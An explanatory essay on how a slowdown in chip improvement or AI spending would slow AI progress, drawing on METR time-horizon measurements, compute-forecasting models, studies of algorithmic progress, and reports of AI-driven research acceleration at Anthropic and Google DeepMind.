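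If customers replaced their chips every nine years instead of every six, replacement orders would fall by a third. As with PCs, that would leave chipmakers less money to develop better chips.

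## How AI progress responds when compute grows more slowly

If chips stopped improving or budgets levelled off, AI developers would have less compute than they had planned for. This would slow AI more if better algorithms come mainly from experiments run on chips, because the shortage would then hurt research as well as training. The slowdown would be smaller if better algorithms come mainly from ideas, or from AI systems that do research themselves.

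### A model linking compute to task length

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) works out what would happen if experiments determined the pace of algorithmic progress. It measures AI ability by time horizon, which the AI evaluation group METR developed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and an AI agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

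METR measures an agent's time horizon by giving it more than a hundred software tasks. It has timed paid professionals completing most of them. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against task length and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that were 90 minutes to 3 hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

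The model has two equations. One links time horizon to training compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, and F is a function that turns their product, effective compute, into a time horizon. The other equation describes how algorithms improve:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder further gains become as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives

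growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Suppose E grows at a steady rate. If algorithms lag behind, the fraction rises and progress speeds up. If they get ahead, the fraction falls and progress slows. Progress therefore settles at the pace where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

These are logarithmic growth rates, so the growth rate of A × C is the sum of the two separate rates. Two more assumptions complete the argument. Training and experimental compute grow together, and F is a power law, which means that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. With γ as the exponent of the power law,

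growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The factors before the last term are constant, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every 7 months. Suppose compute was growing fivefold a year. If chips stopped improving while spending kept growing at its recent pace, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and the doubling time would become 7 × ln 5 / ln 3.6, or about 9 months. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time would be 28 months. Going from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, requires 3.3 doublings. That would take just under two years at the old pace, about two and a half years with 3.6-fold compute growth, and nearly eight years with 1.5-fold growth.

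### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If F is a power law, plotting time horizon against compute, with both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

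The 30 data points covered a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened slightly at the top, possibly because Meta had trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which is too little for the largest. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

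The evidence covers only two model families, and most of the time horizons were estimated from scores on other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does. A curve that bends downwards also fits the data better than a straight line, explaining 97% of the variation. The researchers call the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

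The test also covers only half of the model, the effect of compute when algorithms stay the same. It doesn't show whether algorithms improve more slowly when researchers have less compute for experiments. The model assumes they do, and this assumption has a much larger effect on the forecast. Whitfill and colleagues chose it because it was plausible and kept the equations simple.

If human researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This result uses estimates for OpenAI that give researchers about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress. The difference is small because training compute still has its full effect and because OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year.

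### Month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research and training compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then extended the estimate to 2030 using the company's spending projections, as reported in the press. In this projection, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028, then slows. They forecast that the 50% time horizon will reach one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues.

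More demanding milestones are delayed longer. One-month tasks at 80% reliability arrive seven years late, because the 80% horizon starts shorter and more of its growth has to happen after compute growth slows. The delay also depends on the shape of F. One-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive two years late if F is a straight line and seven years late if it is bent.

The slowdown in this forecast comes entirely from spending. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the compute each dollar buys would keep increasing as it did from 2018 to 2025. Slower improvement in chips would add to the delay.

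### What has happened since

Time horizons have grown faster than the earlier trend of doubling every 7 months. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's current fit gives a doubling time of about 129 days (4.2 months) for models since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. If horizons had kept doubling every 7 months after METR added GPT-5 in August 2025, the leading model of February 2026 would have had a horizon of a little over 4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

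If time horizons grow in strict proportion to compute, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about 14-fold a year to shorten their doubling time from 7 months to 4.2. Estimates of training compute don't suggest such a jump. Progress can evidently speed up without a matching increase in training compute, so the proportional rule is at best a long-run average. A slowdown in compute could still slow progress, but the forecast's main prediction is untested because compute has not yet slowed as the forecast assumed.

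It may also be hard to test with this measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and as of October 2026 it had not published horizons for newer leading models. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes. It is also unclear what a given horizon means for AI research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they do not know which time horizon, if any, would mean that AI could replace a company's human programmers.

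### How fast algorithms improve

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same ability. The slope from the Llama and Qwen test gives a rough estimate. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, it becomes 3.3 times as long in a year, which at that slope takes about 14 times as much effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold in that year, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of about 2.7. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5 from a fuller set of data, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

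Other estimates vary nearly as much, partly because they count different things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a threefold gain a year from initial training and another threefold from later improvements, such as teaching a model to use tools, for a total of ninefold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

The next table shows how much this matters, starting from a 7-month doubling time with compute growing fivefold a year. In the first row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, while in the others it continues at a fixed rate regardless of compute.

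| Algorithmic progress | Doubling time if compute grows 3.6-fold | Doubling time if compute grows 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Slows with compute | 8.8 months | 28 months |
| Stays at 3-fold a year | 8.0 months | 13 months |
| Stays at 10-fold a year | 7.6 months | 10 months |
| Stays at 60-fold a year | 7.4 months | 9 months |

The assumption about algorithms makes little difference if only chips stop improving. If spending also slows, AI progress falls to a quarter of its old pace under one assumption and stays above half under another.

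### Algorithms that work best at large scale

A shortage of compute can slow algorithmic progress even if researchers have plenty of good ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that the most valuable improvements in language models save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of these gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without individual innovations and compared how much compute each model needed to reach the same error. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the move to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at small scale. This is less than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because some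 of the improvements overlap.

Further experiments with models of different sizes showed that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew steadily with compute. The extrapolated advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributed another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be 20-fold, which is less than Moore's law delivers in a decade.

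Some of what looks like a stream of new ideas may be one old idea, the transformer, giving larger gains as compute grows. Compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Even without new inventions, this growth makes recent transformers about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but no more efficient relative to an ordinary transformer. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the annual gain over an LSTM would fall to about 15%.

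The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than leading models have, so the large figures depend on extrapolating far beyond the models tested. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction. But they did not test improvements in training data, and their study stops in 2023, before models that reason at length before answering. Much of those models' ability comes from newer methods that may depend on scale more or less than the transformer does.

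They reach the same conclusion as Whitfill and colleagues in a different way. With less compute, researchers run fewer experiments and gain less from what they already know. They may also miss good ideas, since a method that helps only in large runs can look useless in small ones.

### Whether automated research can replace compute

Whitfill and colleagues admit that their central assumption is open to dispute. It rules out an AI-driven speed-up on a fixed stock of chips, which Tom Davidson and others at Forethought consider possible. Better researchers, human or artificial, can choose more informative experiments and waste fewer, so they learn more from each chip.

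Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out what it would take for this process to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. Better models speed up research, research improves algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

(algorithmic gain per unit of research effort) × (research gain per point of ability) × (points of ability per unit of algorithmic gain) > 1

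They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The first number is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The third is about 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

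Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that each additional point is now worth more than the last.

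At 9%, the product is nearly 0.6, so each gain leads to a further gain about 0.6 times as large, and together they add up to roughly 2.4 times the original. The loop multiplies whatever growth compute and staff provide, so it would also multiply the shortfall if compute grew more slowly. AI research can make up for lost compute growth only if the loop gets stronger, and it could do without compute growth only above the threshold.

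#### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is increasingly speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main estimate, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and guesses that AI's own contribution accounts for about 80% of it.

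The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, and outsiders cannot check the work properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimates to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as before (80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72). Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough at research that a company would choose it over the best human researchers working without AI. In Davidson's simple model, which they cite, superintelligence arrives about a year after the loop of AI improving AI becomes self-sustaining on software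 alone.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly, and thought this would slow AI progress before any speed-up from automation.

#### Did the extra speed come from compute?

METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not compute for experiments. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli considers this a serious gap. A company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more chips, so researchers' output and their compute would tend to rise together. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he reports that AI's share of the acceleration drops below half when he includes the likely growth in research compute.

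He also doubts how much AI helps each researcher. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. Under Tadepalli's formula, losing 30% of compute slows progress by 15% (0.7^0.45 = 0.85), which AI would offset by making each researcher about 1.3 times as fast. If AI instead made each researcher seven times as fast, the figure Tadepalli had used in an earlier analysis, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than its best models, which seems unlikely. But the OpenAI survey compared the newest models with older ones that were already useful, so 1.3 understates the total benefit of AI.

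Google DeepMind's experience also suggests that AI progress depends on compute. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says that DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI ability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. Tadepalli adds that DeepMind caught up with its rivals in 2026 even though its internal models had probably been weaker, which would be odd if AI-assisted research were decisive.

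A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it rests on measurements, unlike his remark, but he may still be right about the weeks since. AI could also be helping a lot while other sources of progress get harder to find, in which case a steady index would not show AI's contribution.

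#### How much extra research it would take

The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers gives a rough idea of how much automation would be enough. With their estimates, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to

1.31 × growth rate of compute + 0.64 × growth rate of research labour

Suppose compute has been growing fivefold a year and labour 1.6-fold. If compute growth falls to 3.6-fold, labour has to grow about 3.2-fold a year to keep time horizons growing at the same pace. AI could plausibly supply that extra labour for a while. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold, labour has to grow 19-fold a year, which is much harder to imagine without a self-sustaining loop.

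Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the formula lets labour replace experiments without limit. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiments. They also warn that AI may speed up some kinds of research, such as tuning the programs that run on chips, and then run out of easy gains.

AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Those assistants use hardware that could otherwise run experiments and train models, so a lab that automates its research may need more compute than before.

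### Training, experiments and everyday use

A lab short of compute would probably protect its largest training runs and cut elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, while experiments used the other 90%. With the same total, OpenAI could have doubled the compute for its final runs by cutting experiments by a ninth, or increased it fivefold, a full year's growth at the old pace, by cutting experiments by 44%. New models could therefore keep improving for a year or so after total compute stopped growing, while the lab fell behind on the research it needed for later ones.

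Models already in use would not get worse, but the cost of running them would fall more slowly. This would matter most for models that reason at length before answering, because each answer costs more to produce. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute. Higher running costs would also limit how many customers a lab could serve, and therefore how much it could earn to pay for its next model.

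### How soon a chip slowdown would show

Suppose chips' performance per dollar had been rising 1.4-fold a year and stopped improving tomorrow, while spending kept growing. A lab buying chips a year from now would get 29% less computing power for its money than it had expected. The shortfall in its total compute would be smaller, because it would still have the chips it bought earlier. If purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's purchases would make up about 60% of the total, and the shortfall would be at most about 17%.

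Training a leading model takes months and testing adds more time, so the first models affected by the shortage would appear in the second year. Algorithmic progress would also slow gradually. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, if doubling the experiments doubles the rate of discovery, algorithmic progress moves halfway to its new, slower pace in about six months. If extra experiments help only half as much (λ = 0.5), it takes about a year.

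Outsiders would find the effect hard to see at first. With a doubling time of 9 months instead of 7, the time horizon after two years would be about 40% shorter than on the old trend, or five months behind. The same slowdown would lengthen METR's current doubling time from 129 days to 162, which is barely outside the confidence interval, even though that interval is based on nearly three years of models. Labs would notice the shortage in their budgets within a year, but outsiders might need two to four years to be confident of it from the models alone.

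If spending also slowed, so that compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the change would be obvious much sooner. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the time horizon after two years would be about a sixth of what it would have been on the old trend.

AI-assisted research could also completely hide a mild slowdown. In the proportional model, cutting compute growth from fivefold to 3.6-fold slows progress by a fifth. Even METR's lower estimate of the recent acceleration, 1.4 times, would more than offset that. A chip slowdown that began in 2027 might then appear only as slightly disappointing growth, with progress still faster than in 2024.
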